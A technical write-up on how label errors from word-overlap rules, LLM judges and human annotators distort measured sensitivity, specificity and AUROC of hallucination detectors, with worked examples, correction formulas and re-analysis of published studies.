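Most answers in a random sample will be ones the labeler marked right, so evaluators often prefer to check equal numbers of answers marked right and marked wrong. This design is sound as long as the analysis accounts for the equal split.

In the running example, suppose experts check 100 of the 260 answers marked wrong and 100 of the 740 marked right, drawn at random.

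| | Experts: wrong | Experts: right | Checked | In the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked wrong | 69 | 31 | 100 | 260 |
| Marked right | 3 | 97 | 100 | 740 |

Reading down the columns gives a sensitivity of 69/72, or 0.96, and a specificity of 97/128, or 0.76. The true value of both is 0.90. The experts checked 38% of the answers marked wrong but only 14% of those marked right, so the sample has too few of the wrong answers the labeler missed and of the right answers it accepted. Medical statisticians call this verification bias.

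To remove it, let each checked answer stand for the answers in its group that nobody checked. A checked answer marked wrong counts 2.6 times (260/100) and one marked right counts 7.4 times (740/100). The four cells become 179.4, 80.6, 22.2 and 717.8, which gives a sensitivity of 179.4/201.6, or 0.89, and a specificity of 717.8/798.4, or 0.90. If $m$ is the share of all answers marked wrong, the same calculation is

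$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{m\,\text{PPV}}{m\,\text{PPV}+(1-m)(1-\text{NPV})}$$

$$\text{specificity}=\frac{(1-m)\,\text{NPV}}{(1-m)\,\text{NPV}+m(1-\text{PPV})}$$

PPV and NPV need no weighting because the experts checked a random sample of each row. Calculated directly from the rows, PPV is 69/100 and NPV is 97/100.

Begg and Greenes published the correction in 1983 for medical studies in which patients who tested positive were more likely to get the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 people screened for cancer by imaging. Of the 100 with abnormal images, 75 had a biopsy and 50 of those had cancer. Of the 400 with normal images, 40 had a biopsy and 5 of those had cancer. Among the biopsied patients alone, imaging has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity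 of 58%. After correction, the sensitivity is 57% and the specificity is 91%.

*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that the method assumes the choice of whom to check depended only on the test result. If something else also influenced the choice, the predictive values can be biased too. This would happen if, among the answers marked right, the evaluator picked those with high detector scores. The evaluator can still favor high scores, but must record each answer's probability of selection and weight each checked answer by one over that probability. Weighting can't account for answers that had no chance of selection.

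Weighting removes the bias but can leave a very imprecise estimate. In the example, all the information about the labeler's misses comes from three answers, each counted 7.4 times. The estimated sensitivity would be 0.96 if the experts had found one miss instead of three, and 0.80 if they had found six. The 95% interval for 3 out of 100 is 1.0% to 8.5%, which by itself allows sensitivities from about 0.74 to 0.96. Cronin and Vickers saw the same instability in their cancer example, where going from two missed cancers to one raised the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%.

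Splitting 200 expert labels equally between answers marked wrong and answers marked right is therefore not always best. A simple random sample would contain about 52 answers marked wrong and 148 marked right. In the example, using the random sample instead lowers the standard error of sensitivity from about 0.056 to 0.047 but raises the standard error of specificity from about 0.014 to 0.019. Lee and colleagues propose dividing the expert labels adaptively, which shortens the interval for a model's corrected accuracy.

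How checks are spread across scores can matter more than how many there are. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people with a test whose true AUROC was 0.750. When 10% of the people were checked, mostly those with high scores, 95% of the corrected AUROCs fell between 0.577 and 0.860. Spreading the same number of checks more evenly over the scores gave a narrower range, 0.677 to 0.820. Checking 60% of the people but almost nobody in the lowest 30% of scores gave a range of 0.552 to 0.819, hardly narrower than the first. An evaluator who sends experts mainly the answers that a detector flags has the same problem.

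### Samples chosen for their conflicts

When two labelers disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but both can be wrong when they agree, so experts have to check at least some of the agreed cases as well. In medical testing, checking only the disagreements is called discrepant resolution, and the FDA says in its guidance that it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from it. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues list modified versions that also check some of the agreed cases, but want more research on whether these remove enough of the bias.

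The human study in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows that such a sample is hard to interpret. It compares two automatic labeling methods, ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and GPT-4o-mini as a judge, against human verdicts on 200 answers by Mistral 7B to questions from Google searches. Three volunteers, recruited from friends and acquaintances, marked each answer. Refusals counted as wrong.

| Labeler | Precision | Recall | Agreement |
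|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

When "wrong" is the positive condition, precision is the PPV and recall is the sensitivity. The abstract describes ROUGE as having high recall and very low precision, which matches the table. The main text, however, describes ROUGE as having high precision and missing many hallucinations. It also describes the judge's recall as much higher than ROUGE's, although the two are identical.

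The counts inferred from the published figures fit a sample in which people found 70 answers wrong and 130 right. The judge and ROUGE each marked 67 of the 70 wrong answers as wrong, but the judge also marked 24 of the right answers as wrong, and ROUGE marked 100 of them as wrong. The two labelers therefore differ only in specificity, which is 0.82 for the judge and 0.23 for ROUGE. With these counts, the "agreement" column works out to be Cohen's kappa.

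These rates don't apply to the whole dataset, because the 200 answers were chosen with conflicts between the two labelers in mind. The main text describes a random selection with a balanced representation of conflicts, while the appendix describes a set made up of conflicts. The appendix's description can't be literally true, because if the labelers disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would mark each wrong answer as wrong, and their recalls would add up to 1 instead of 1.914. The sample is still clearly unusual, since the judge marked 45.5% of it wrong, compared with 61% to 64% of Mistral's answers to the full set of questions, depending on the prompt.

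Reweighting would require the human verdicts for each of the four combinations of ROUGE label and judge label, which the published totals don't include. The sample is useful for its stated purpose of studying how ROUGE fails, since it shows that ROUGE rejects many right answers that the judge accepts. It is weaker evidence for the judge's error rates, although the study later uses the judge's labels to re-score detectors.

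### When the experts are wrong

Expert labels contain errors too, particularly when checking an answer means reading a long document. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers that models generated when given source texts. The texts average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Eighteen annotators marked each sentence of an answer as supported by the text, contradicted by it, not mentioned, or supplementary. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time.

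Agreement helps because two people who err independently will seldom make the same mistake. With only two possible labels and independent errors, two annotators who are each right 77% of the time would be right in

$$\frac{0.77^2}{0.77^2+0.23^2}=0.92$$

of the cases where they agree. The measured 89% is slightly lower, probably because some sentences mislead everyone. By the same arithmetic, a majority of three independent annotators would be right 87% of the time, and a majority of five 92%. Shared difficulties reduce these gains as well.

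For the first third of the data, Chen and colleagues had two annotators label each sentence. To save labor, they collected two more votes only if the first two disagreed, and another two if no label then had three of the four votes. For the rest of the data, they used a statistical model of each annotator's errors to identify and drop several weak annotators, and collected three votes on every answer. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several annotators, was still only 0.46 on cases with three independent votes. The three experts in *HALP* reached 0.89.

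Even modest expert error can distort the measured rates. In the running example, suppose the experts judge 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong answers correctly, and their errors are unrelated to the labeler's. They will mark 230 answers as wrong, of which 40 are right. The labeler correctly accepts most of those 40, but these count as misses, so the labeler's sensitivity appears to be 0.76 instead of 0.90. If the experts are right 89% of the time, it appears to be 0.64. Measured specificity hardly changes, at 0.89 and 0.88. If the experts and the labeler instead tend to make errors on the same answers, the labeler can look better than it is.

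Disagreements between annotators should therefore go to an adjudicator, another expert who sees the evidence and decides. The adjudicator must not know the judge's verdict, and that verdict must not determine which answers get a second look. The FDA guidance on medical reference standards likewise says that a rule for ordering further tests is not valid if it uses the result of the test under evaluation. Reopening only the cases where the judge and the experts disagree can raise the judge's apparent accuracy but never lower it, because the errors they share are never corrected.

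All the answers should also get the same kind of check. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple arm test for elbow fractures, in which patients with a positive result were supposed to get an X-ray and the others a telephone call about a week later. However, 181 of the others had an X-ray anyway. Judged by X-rays alone, the test's negative predictive value was lower than the study had reported and below the 97% that doctors wanted. Sending the answers marked wrong to specialists and giving the rest a quick look would create the same problem.

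### Error rates by dataset, length and answering model

A labeler's sensitivity and specificity depend on what it is labeling. Chen and colleagues ran one judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a model from 2024), with the same prompt on four benchmarks, giving it the source text but no reference answer. Its specificity in the table below is calculated from their published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Benchmark | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
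|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| RAGTruth | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Dolly | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Sensitivity is 0.87 on HaluEval, where a model was asked to write the wrong answers, and 0.66 on Dolly, where the errors arose naturally. RAGTruth has the lowest PPV despite having the highest specificity, because only about 18% of its test answers are wrong.

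The rate of wrong labels also depends on the answering model and its prompt. In *The Illusion of Progress*, when the prompt included examples of short answers, ROUGE marked 28.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the Google questions right and the judge marked 29.2% right. For Mistral without examples, the figures were 7.8% and 39.0%, so the two labelers disagreed on at least 31% of the answers. The likely reason is that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the ROUGE threshold, whether or not they were true. A wordy model therefore has many more correct answers marked wrong than a terse one.

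Length affects model judges too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how much harmless padding sways judges that choose the better of two responses. The bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and still about 0.13 for the strongest. The paper recommends reporting bias separately for each part of the data. Length can also cause errors when sentence labels are combined into one label for the whole answer. TRIVIA+ follows the usual practice of counting an answer as unfaithful if any sentence in it is. If annotators wrongly reject 5% of faithful sentences, and these errors are independent, a fully faithful answer has a 5% chance of being labeled unfaithful if it has one sentence and a 23% chance if it has five.

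When wrong answers are very rare, a judge with a small error rate can produce every "hallucinated" label by mistake. In *HALP*, GPT-4 marked 15 of Qwen2.5-VL's answers to 1,720 questions about relationships (0.87%) as hallucinated. A judge that wrongly rejected 1% of right answers would produce about 17 such labels even if the model never hallucinated. The overall agreement of 97% can't rule out such an error rate.

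Dividing a validation sample into groups can quickly make each group too small. If 200 random answers are split evenly over four datasets and a fifth are wrong in each, every dataset has only ten wrong answers. A labeler that catches nine of the ten has an estimated sensitivity of 0.90, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.98. Evaluators therefore have to decide in advance which groupings matter most for their comparison, usually dataset and answering model, and draw enough answers from each group. If they then pool the results, they should weight each group by its share of the test set, as they do for answers marked wrong and right.

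## What label errors do to AUROC when they are unrelated to the detector

An evaluator can use the labeler's predictive values, estimated from a validation sample, to calculate how far label errors distort AUROC. The calculation is simple if the errors are conditionally independent of the detector's scores, given the true labels. In that case, the distance between AUROC and 0.5 shrinks by the same proportion for every detector tested on the same labels.

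### Deriving the shrinkage formula

AUROC compares pairs of answers, one marked wrong and one marked right. In the running example, the labeler marked 260 answers wrong and 740 right, which makes 260 × 740 = 192,400 pairs. Both labels are correct in only about two thirds of these pairs, but the evaluator treats them all as correctly labeled. The pairs divide as follows, where $A$ is the detector's true AUROC.

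| Answer marked wrong is truly | Answer marked right is truly | Pairs | Share | Chance that the answer marked wrong scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 180 × 720 = 129,600 | 0.674 | $A$ |
| wrong | wrong | 180 × 20 = 3,600 | 0.019 | 0.5 |
| right | right | 80 × 720 = 57,600 | 0.299 | 0.5 |
| right | wrong | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | 0.008 | $1-A$ |

The last column depends on conditional independence, which means that the 180 wrong answers the labeler caught have the same score distribution as all 200, and the 720 right answers it accepted have the same distribution as all 800. The detector therefore orders the first kind of pair correctly with probability $A$. When both answers are truly wrong or both are truly right, their scores come from the same distribution, so either is equally likely to be higher. Ties count as half, so the chance is exactly 0.5 even for a detector like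 discrete semantic entropy that gives many answers the same score. In the last row both labels are wrong, so the detector gets credit only when it orders the two answers incorrectly.

The observed AUROC is the average of the last column, weighted by the shares. For a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85, this is 0.674 × 0.85 + 0.318 × 0.5 + 0.008 × 0.15 = 0.733. The shares are products of the predictive values, so in general

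$$A_{\text{obs}} = A\,\text{PPV}\,\text{NPV} + \tfrac12\big[\text{PPV}(1-\text{NPV}) + (1-\text{PPV})\text{NPV}\big] + (1-A)(1-\text{PPV})(1-\text{NPV})$$

The four shares add up to 1, so subtracting 0.5 from each of the four chances subtracts 0.5 from the total. The two middle terms disappear, which leaves

$$A_{\text{obs}} - 0.5 = (A - 0.5)\big[\text{PPV}\,\text{NPV} - (1-\text{PPV})(1-\text{NPV})\big]$$

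Multiplying out the square bracket gives the result:

$$A_{\text{obs}} - 0.5 = (\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1)(A - 0.5)$$

The multiplier PPV + NPV − 1 is the shrinkage factor. In the example it is 0.692 + 0.973 − 1 = 0.665. A true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.733 and a true 0.80 becomes 0.700, so the better detector still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 0.05 to 0.033. Even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.833. If a detector's measured AUROC is well above that ceiling, its scores are probably related to the label errors.

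Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved this formula for machine learning in general. They wrote $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the shares of mislabeled examples among those labeled positive and those labeled negative, which are 1 − PPV and 1 − NPV here:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{corr}} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\text{AUC} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

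Their proof starts instead from the balanced error, which is the average of a classifier's false positive and false negative rates at one threshold. Label errors pull the balanced error toward 0.5 by the same factor. AUROC can be written as an average of balanced errors over many thresholds, so it moves toward 0.5 in the same way.

Menon and colleagues studied training on corrupted labels. Because the relation between clean and corrupted AUROC is a rising straight line, the scoring rule with the highest AUROC on corrupted labels also has the highest AUROC on clean ones, and finding it doesn't require knowing $\alpha$ or $\beta$. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits them with showing this first. Menon and colleagues also proved that, among weighted sums of the two error rates, only the balanced error keeps a straight-line relation under every corruption of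 this kind, so plain accuracy has no such guarantee.

Santilli and colleagues derived the four-part sum for hallucination detectors, but their notation is easy to misread. "TPR" and "TNR" normally mean sensitivity and specificity. They use "TPR" for the share of answers marked correct that are correct, which is NPV in the convention used here, and their "TNR" is PPV. A reader who inserted the labeler's sensitivity and specificity, both 0.90, would get a factor of 0.80 and expect an AUROC of 0.78 instead of 0.733.

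### AUROC comes to depend on prevalence

Santilli and colleagues describe the four quantities in their formula as constant properties of the labeler. They are constant across detectors tested on the same answers, but predictive values change with the share of wrong answers, and so does the shrinkage factor. If $\pi$ is the prevalence and $m$ is the share of answers marked wrong,

$$\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1 = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{m(1-m)}\,(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)$$

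The table applies this to the labeler from the running example, whose sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.90 throughout.

| Truly wrong | PPV | NPV | Shrinkage factor | True 0.85 becomes | True 0.80 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.740 |
| 20% | 0.692 | 0.973 | 0.665 | 0.733 | 0.700 |
| 10% | 0.500 | 0.988 | 0.488 | 0.671 | 0.646 |
| 5% | 0.321 | 0.994 | 0.316 | 0.610 | 0.595 |
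| 1% | 0.083 | 0.999 | 0.082 | 0.529 | 0.525 |

At 5%, most of the answers marked wrong are actually right. About two thirds of the pairs therefore compare two right answers, which the detector can only order by chance, so a good detector gets a mediocre AUROC.

AUROC depends on prevalence when labels are noisy, but not when they are true. With true labels, it compares a random wrong answer with a random right one, so the number of each doesn't matter. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* supports this with six models, whose AUROC stayed mostly flat as prevalence changed, with minor fluctuations when prevalence was extremely low.

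*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows in simulations that sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) also vary with prevalence when the reference standard is imperfect. According to the paper, researchers with unbalanced classes often choose these measures because they expect them not to depend on prevalence.

A medical simulation shows this effect at a single threshold. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) simulated a new test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70, and a reference test with 0.90 for both. The two tests' errors were independent. The new test's uncorrected sensitivity approached its true value only as prevalence approached 100%, and its uncorrected specificity only as prevalence approached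 zero. At 30% prevalence, these settings imply an apparent sensitivity of 0.70 and specificity of 0.68. Youden's J therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.37, the true value multiplied by the shrinkage factor for that prevalence, 0.75.

This matters most when evaluators compare results from different test sets. Suppose a company replaces its answering model with a better one, and the share of wrong answers falls from 20% to 5%. If the labeler and the detector's true AUROC of 0.85 stay the same, the measured AUROC will fall from 0.733 to 0.610. The company might conclude that the detector doesn't work on the new model, although only the labels have become less reliable.

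The kind of label error also matters. Two labelers can each have a sensitivity and specificity that sum to 1.80 but make different errors. One misses 20% of the wrong answers and raises no false alarms, while the other catches every wrong answer but marks 20% of the right ones wrong. When 20% of the answers are wrong, the first labeler has a shrinkage factor of 0.952, so a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.833. The second has a factor of 0.556, which lowers the measured AUROC to 0.694. When wrong answers are in the minority, false alarms reduce the measured AUROC more than misses at the same rate because there are more right answers to mislabel.

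The right-or-wrong judge that Feng and colleagues tested resembles the second labeler, with a sensitivity of 0.973 and a specificity of 0.802. If its errors were independent of the detector's scores, it would lower a true AUROC of 0.85 to a measured 0.690. An evaluator who can change the judge's prompt should therefore usually adjust the judge's strictness first.

### The formula for balanced classes

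Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula for labels that flip at random with probability $p$:

$$A_{\text{obs}} = A(1-2p) + p$$

With $p$ = 0.10 and a true AUROC of 0.85, the formula gives 0.78, but the correct value in the running example is 0.733. The formula assumes that 10% of the answers in each labeled group are mislabeled. A labeler that errs on 10% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones meets that assumption only if there are equal numbers of both. When 20% of the answers are wrong, 31% of the "wrong" labels and 3% of the "right" labels are errors. Ielanskyi and colleagues state the assumption of equal numbers in their appendix, but omit it where they give the formula in the main text.

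The same appendix has a second formula, for labels that are wrong on particular answers, which uses the mislabeled share of each labeled group separately. It also works here. If 80 of the 260 answers in one group and 20 of the 740 in the other are mislabeled, and the AUROC is the same among mislabeled answers as among the rest, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.733. Ielanskyi and colleagues say that it reduces to the simpler formula when flips are random and the sample is large, but the classes must also be balanced. They tested the second formula on synthetic data with initial AUROCs of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, distorting 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels, and found practically no bias with about 1,000 answers.

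Amit and colleagues reached the balanced result independently when they explained why their SALT benchmark avoids fallible labels. For $e$ random errors among $N$ answers, they found an expected shift of

$$\frac{e}{N}\,|2A-1|$$

This is the same formula with $p = e/N$, and it matched their simulations with 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels wrong. They call label noise a "quality-dependent compressor" because it barely changes an AUROC near 0.5 and lowers the highest ones most. In their example, 10% noise reduces a perfect score to 0.90. The loss is greater when the classes are unbalanced. The labeler in the running example would reduce a perfect score to 0.833 if 20% of the answers were wrong, and to 0.658 if 5% were.

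### When the ranking survives

In their main text, Santilli and colleagues call AUROC "noisy but unbiased" when label errors are independent of the detector's scores, but their appendix shows that it is biased toward 0.5. The two statements conflict if "unbiased" has its usual statistical meaning of being right on average. The main text also says that scores may regress toward 0.5 without systematically favoring any method, so "unbiased" is best read as a claim about comparisons between detectors. Independent errors distort the AUROC values but, on average, leave the detectors in the right order.

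The ranking of detectors is preserved only if the shrinkage factor is positive. Santilli and colleagues state this as a condition on products of their four quantities, which is equivalent to PPV + NPV > 1. The equation with prevalence shows that this is the same as the labeler's sensitivity and specificity adding up to more than 1, or its two error rates adding up to less than 1. If the error rates add up to exactly 1, the answers marked wrong and the answers marked right contain the same proportion of truly wrong answers, and every detector gets an AUROC of 0.5. If they add up to more than 1, the ranking reverses. Most judges are far from this limit, but the error rates of the weakest one that Zhang and Martinez measured added up to 0.91.

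The factor must also be the same for every detector in the comparison. It is the same when all the detectors score the same answers against one set of labels, but not when the figures come from different studies. With the labeler from the running example, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 gets 0.740 on a test set where half the answers are wrong. A better detector, with a true AUROC of 0.85, gets 0.733 on a test set where a fifth are wrong.

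Averaging AUROC over datasets can reverse the ranking of detectors even within one study. Suppose half the answers are wrong in one dataset and 5% in another, so the shrinkage factors are 0.800 and 0.316.

| | First dataset, true | Second dataset, true | Average, true | Average, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector X | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.692 |
| Detector Y | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.669 |

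Y has the higher true average AUROC, but X has the higher observed average because it does well on the dataset where the labels shrink AUROC less. The observed order is still correct within each dataset, so evaluators who report an average should also report each dataset separately. Pooling answers from all datasets into a single AUROC is riskier, because the scores and the labeler's error rates can both differ between datasets, which breaks conditional independence.

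All of this assumes that the errors are unrelated to the scores. For balanced data, Amit and colleagues give $2e/N$ as the largest possible shift in AUROC from $e$ errors. With 10% of the labels wrong, the most damaging errors could therefore move AUROC by up to 0.20, whereas random errors would move it by 0.07 if the true AUROC were 0.85.

### Close rankings in finite test sets

The shrinkage formula gives the expected AUROC, but the AUROC measured on any particular test set also varies by chance. Santilli and colleagues acknowledge this but say that comparisons remain valid with appropriate sample sizes. Label errors increase the sample size needed because they shrink the difference in AUROC between detectors.

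*The Alignment Tax* (2026) shows roughly how much AUROC can vary by chance in a typical evaluation. It tested one uncertainty signal on 790 questions and found an AUROC of 0.571 (95% interval 0.526 to 0.617) with labels from a word-overlap rule, and 0.599 (0.563 to 0.634) with labels from a small model judge. These intervals are 0.091 and 0.071 wide, more than twice the 0.033 gap left between the two detectors in the running example. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because two detectors tested on the same answers share much of their chance variation, so the difference between their AUROCs varies less than the difference between two unrelated AUROCs would.

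A rough calculation for the running example allows for this. It assumes that the two detectors' scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 among answers with the same true status. The table shows the chance that the detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 beats the one with 0.85 on a test set of 1,000 answers.

| Truly wrong | With true labels | With the noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
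| 20% | about 0.1% | about 2% |
| 5% | about 5% | about 26% |

When 20% of the answers are wrong, the ranking of these two detectors is fairly reliable. When 5% are wrong, the ranking is incorrect about one time in four. The same calculation implies that matching the reliability of true labels takes about two and a half times as many answers with noisy labels when 20% of the answers are wrong, and about seven times as many when 5% are. Adding answers makes the ranking more reliable but does not bring the AUROC values closer to their true values.

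Random errors can also favor one detector on a particular test set. Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that label noise acts like a distortion tied to particular answers unless the evaluator averages over it. If a judge mislabels several answers on which detector X was right and detector Y was wrong, X's AUROC falls relative to Y's, although a rerun of the judge might have lowered Y's instead. They resampled judges with different models and prompts and found that the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC could reach 0.04 with a single judge. Averaging the AUROCs from four judges roughly halved that standard deviation. The average is still too close to 0.5, because each judge's errors move the AUROC in that direction.

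Independent errors can't easily explain every change in ranking, however. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) compares the AUROC of seven uncertainty methods under various judges with an "oracle" AUROC, which stands in for the true value. Under the judges' labels, the AUROC of the worst methods changed very little or even rose. Shrinkage predicts this, since it barely moves an AUROC near 0.5 and raises one below it. But judges with an F1 below 0.3 also ranked the worst methods between second and fourth instead of last. Independent errors could do this by chance if the shrinkage factor were close to zero. The pattern was similar across repeated subsamples of the prompts, so a few unusual prompts are unlikely to be the cause. More likely, some of the judges' errors were related to the detectors' scores.

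## When the labels and the detector err for the same reason

The shrinkage formula assumes that the labeler's errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. It fails if one feature of an answer both misleads the labeler and raises or lowers the score. AUROC can then be too high as well as too low, by a different amount for each detector. Researchers have studied answer length more than any other such feature.

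### A detector that only measures length

Suppose a test set has 1,000 answers, half of them long and half short, and 20% of each group are wrong. A detector scores every long answer 1 and every short answer 0. Half of the wrong answers and half of the right ones are long, so the detector's true AUROC is 0.50. The labeler marks every wrong answer wrong, but it also marks 20% of the right long answers wrong, perhaps because the extra words lower their overlap with the reference.

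| | Long | Short | Total | Share long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked wrong | 180 | 100 | 280 | 0.643 |
| Marked right | 320 | 400 | 720 | 0.444 |

When a score has only two values, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two groups' shares of high scores. Here that is 0.5 + (0.643 − 0.444)/2 = 0.60.

The labeler is correct on 92% of the answers. If its 80 errors had fallen evenly on long and short answers, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.50. A detector whose scores are unrelated to length would need a true AUROC of 0.64 to reach 0.60 with these labels.

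The same labeler can also make a good detector look worse than it is. Suppose a second detector flags 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, for a true AUROC of 0.75, and the right answers it flags are all short. The right answers that the labeler wrongly rejects are all long, so this detector gives them low scores, and each one counts against it. The last row of the table shows the effect of a stricter labeler, which rejects half of the right long answers.

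| Right long answers marked wrong | Length detector | Second detector | Second detector, same number of unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 20% | 0.599 | 0.639 | 0.679 |
| 50% | 0.708 | 0.542 | 0.625 |

In the last row, the useless detector scores far higher than the useful one. Real labelers can be even stricter. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, token F1 gave correct answers only a third of the credit they deserved.

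Santilli and colleagues give the general rule that the measured AUROC is too high when the labeler tends to wrongly accept answers the detector is confident about, and too low when the tendency is reversed. The detector and the labeler don't normally see each other's output, so any link between their errors has to come from the question or the answer. Besides length, Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words as a source, because they can make a model less certain and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

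They also go too far in saying that any bias shared by the labeler and detector skews the ranking. A labeler's errors on right answers can favor a detector while its errors on wrong answers count against that detector, and the two effects can cancel. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* found that they roughly canceled for semantic entropy when the labels came from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1.

Ielanskyi and colleagues' second formula, for errors tied to particular answers, captures only part of the effect. It assumes the detector orders every pair with exactly one wrong label at random, which would give the length detector an AUROC of 0.52. Most of the distortion comes from those pairs. Correct long answers labeled incorrect score higher than answers labeled correct 78% of the time, counting ties as half.

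### Length and word-overlap labels

Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect by holding the detectors' scores fixed and changing only the labeler. They used seven labelers, including word-overlap rules, embedding similarity, AlignScore and a prompted judge (Qwen2.5 72B). Falcon 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and two versions of Mistral 7B answered questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, SimpleQA and NQ-Open, with a prompt asking for a single brief but complete sentence. Eight detectors scored the answers, including sequence probability, perplexity, semantic entropy and the two sets of probes.

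The scores of several detectors, including sequence probability, rose or fell with answer length. ROUGE-L F1 also depended heavily on length, even among answers whose correctness all annotators agreed on, and it favored short answers. AlignScore and the prompted judge did not show this dependence.

Santilli and colleagues tested whether the two biases interact by adding two baselines that only count the tokens or characters in an answer. These baselines were competitive with the real detectors under word-overlap and embedding labels, but came last under labels from AlignScore or the prompted judge. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and the probes also changed greatly. Santilli and colleagues think the same interaction may explain why sequence probability ranked so high in LM-Polygraph, an earlier benchmark of uncertainty methods.

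All 450 answers in the human study came from Qwen2.5 7B. The three labelers that agreed most with the annotators (AlignScore, the prompted judge, and ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1) also produced the most stable rankings of detectors.

This is good but indirect evidence that the length baselines succeed because of label errors. The human labels cover one of the four models, and the comparison of detectors uses automated labels throughout. The annotators were also told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so their labels can't reveal errors caused by a faulty reference, and a judge using the same reference would make the same errors.

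Many published comparisons could have this problem. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation from the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research. To label correctness, 19 papers used word overlap, 14 used exact or fuzzy matching, 11 used similarity of meaning, and 26 used a model judge. Some papers used more than one method.

### Re-scoring published detectors with a judge

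*The Illusion of Progress* scored six detectors twice, once with labels from ROUGE-L F1 at a threshold of 0.3 and once with labels from GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered between 3,610 and 4,150 questions from each of three datasets. Switching labels changed the detectors' scores most for Mistral on NQ-Open, when the prompt contained no example answers.

| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels | Share of distance from 0.5 that remains |
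|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.42 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.45 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.24 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.68 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.67 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.06 |

Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet all measure how varied the model's hidden states are. Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first, and perplexity drops from third to fifth.

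The abstract reports a drop of up to 45.9% for perplexity, whose AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the difference divided by the lower value. Divided by the starting value, the drop is 31.5%. Another table in the paper divides by the ROUGE figure, so eRank's average drop for Llama appears as both 20.2% and 16.7%. Neither method is very informative for AUROC, because random guessing already gives 0.5. Perplexity's margin over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a drop of 76%.

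The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, tests whether the labelers' errors are independent of the detectors' scores. If they were, each labeler would shrink every detector's distance from 0.5 by a factor that is the same for all detectors, and the ratio would be the same in every row. Instead it runs from 0.06 to 0.68, too wide a range to be chance with 3,610 questions. At least one labeler's errors are therefore related to the scores.

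ROUGE is the more likely cause. It consistently marked answers of more than 100 tokens as wrong, even when they were true, so a detector could do well by giving long answers high scores. On Mistral, Eigenscore and eRank correlate with answer length at 0.89 and 0.80. Including short example answers in the prompt, which makes answers more uniform, reduced eRank's average drop for Llama from 0.127 to 0.029.

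The paper also tested length directly by repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers, which adds words but no information. With four repetitions, AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964. Repetition can change an answer's label by lowering its F1. The answer "It was painted by Claude Monet" has an F1 of 0.5 against the reference "Claude Monet" and passes the threshold of 0.3, but it fails with an F1 of 0.29 when written twice.

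Length doesn't easily explain the headline result, though. On Mistral, perplexity correlates at −0.42 with length, so it is lower for long answers, which ROUGE tends to label incorrect. This should have reduced perplexity's AUROC under ROUGE. On Llama the correlation is 0.84, yet perplexity's AUROC on NQ-Open barely changed, from 0.709 to 0.700. The correlations may come from the prompt with example answers, or ROUGE and perplexity may share some other bias.

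Other detectors scored higher with the better labels. On Llama's TriviaQA answers, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.769 to 0.832 and perplexity's from 0.733 to 0.789, as one would expect if the better labels only removed some random noise.

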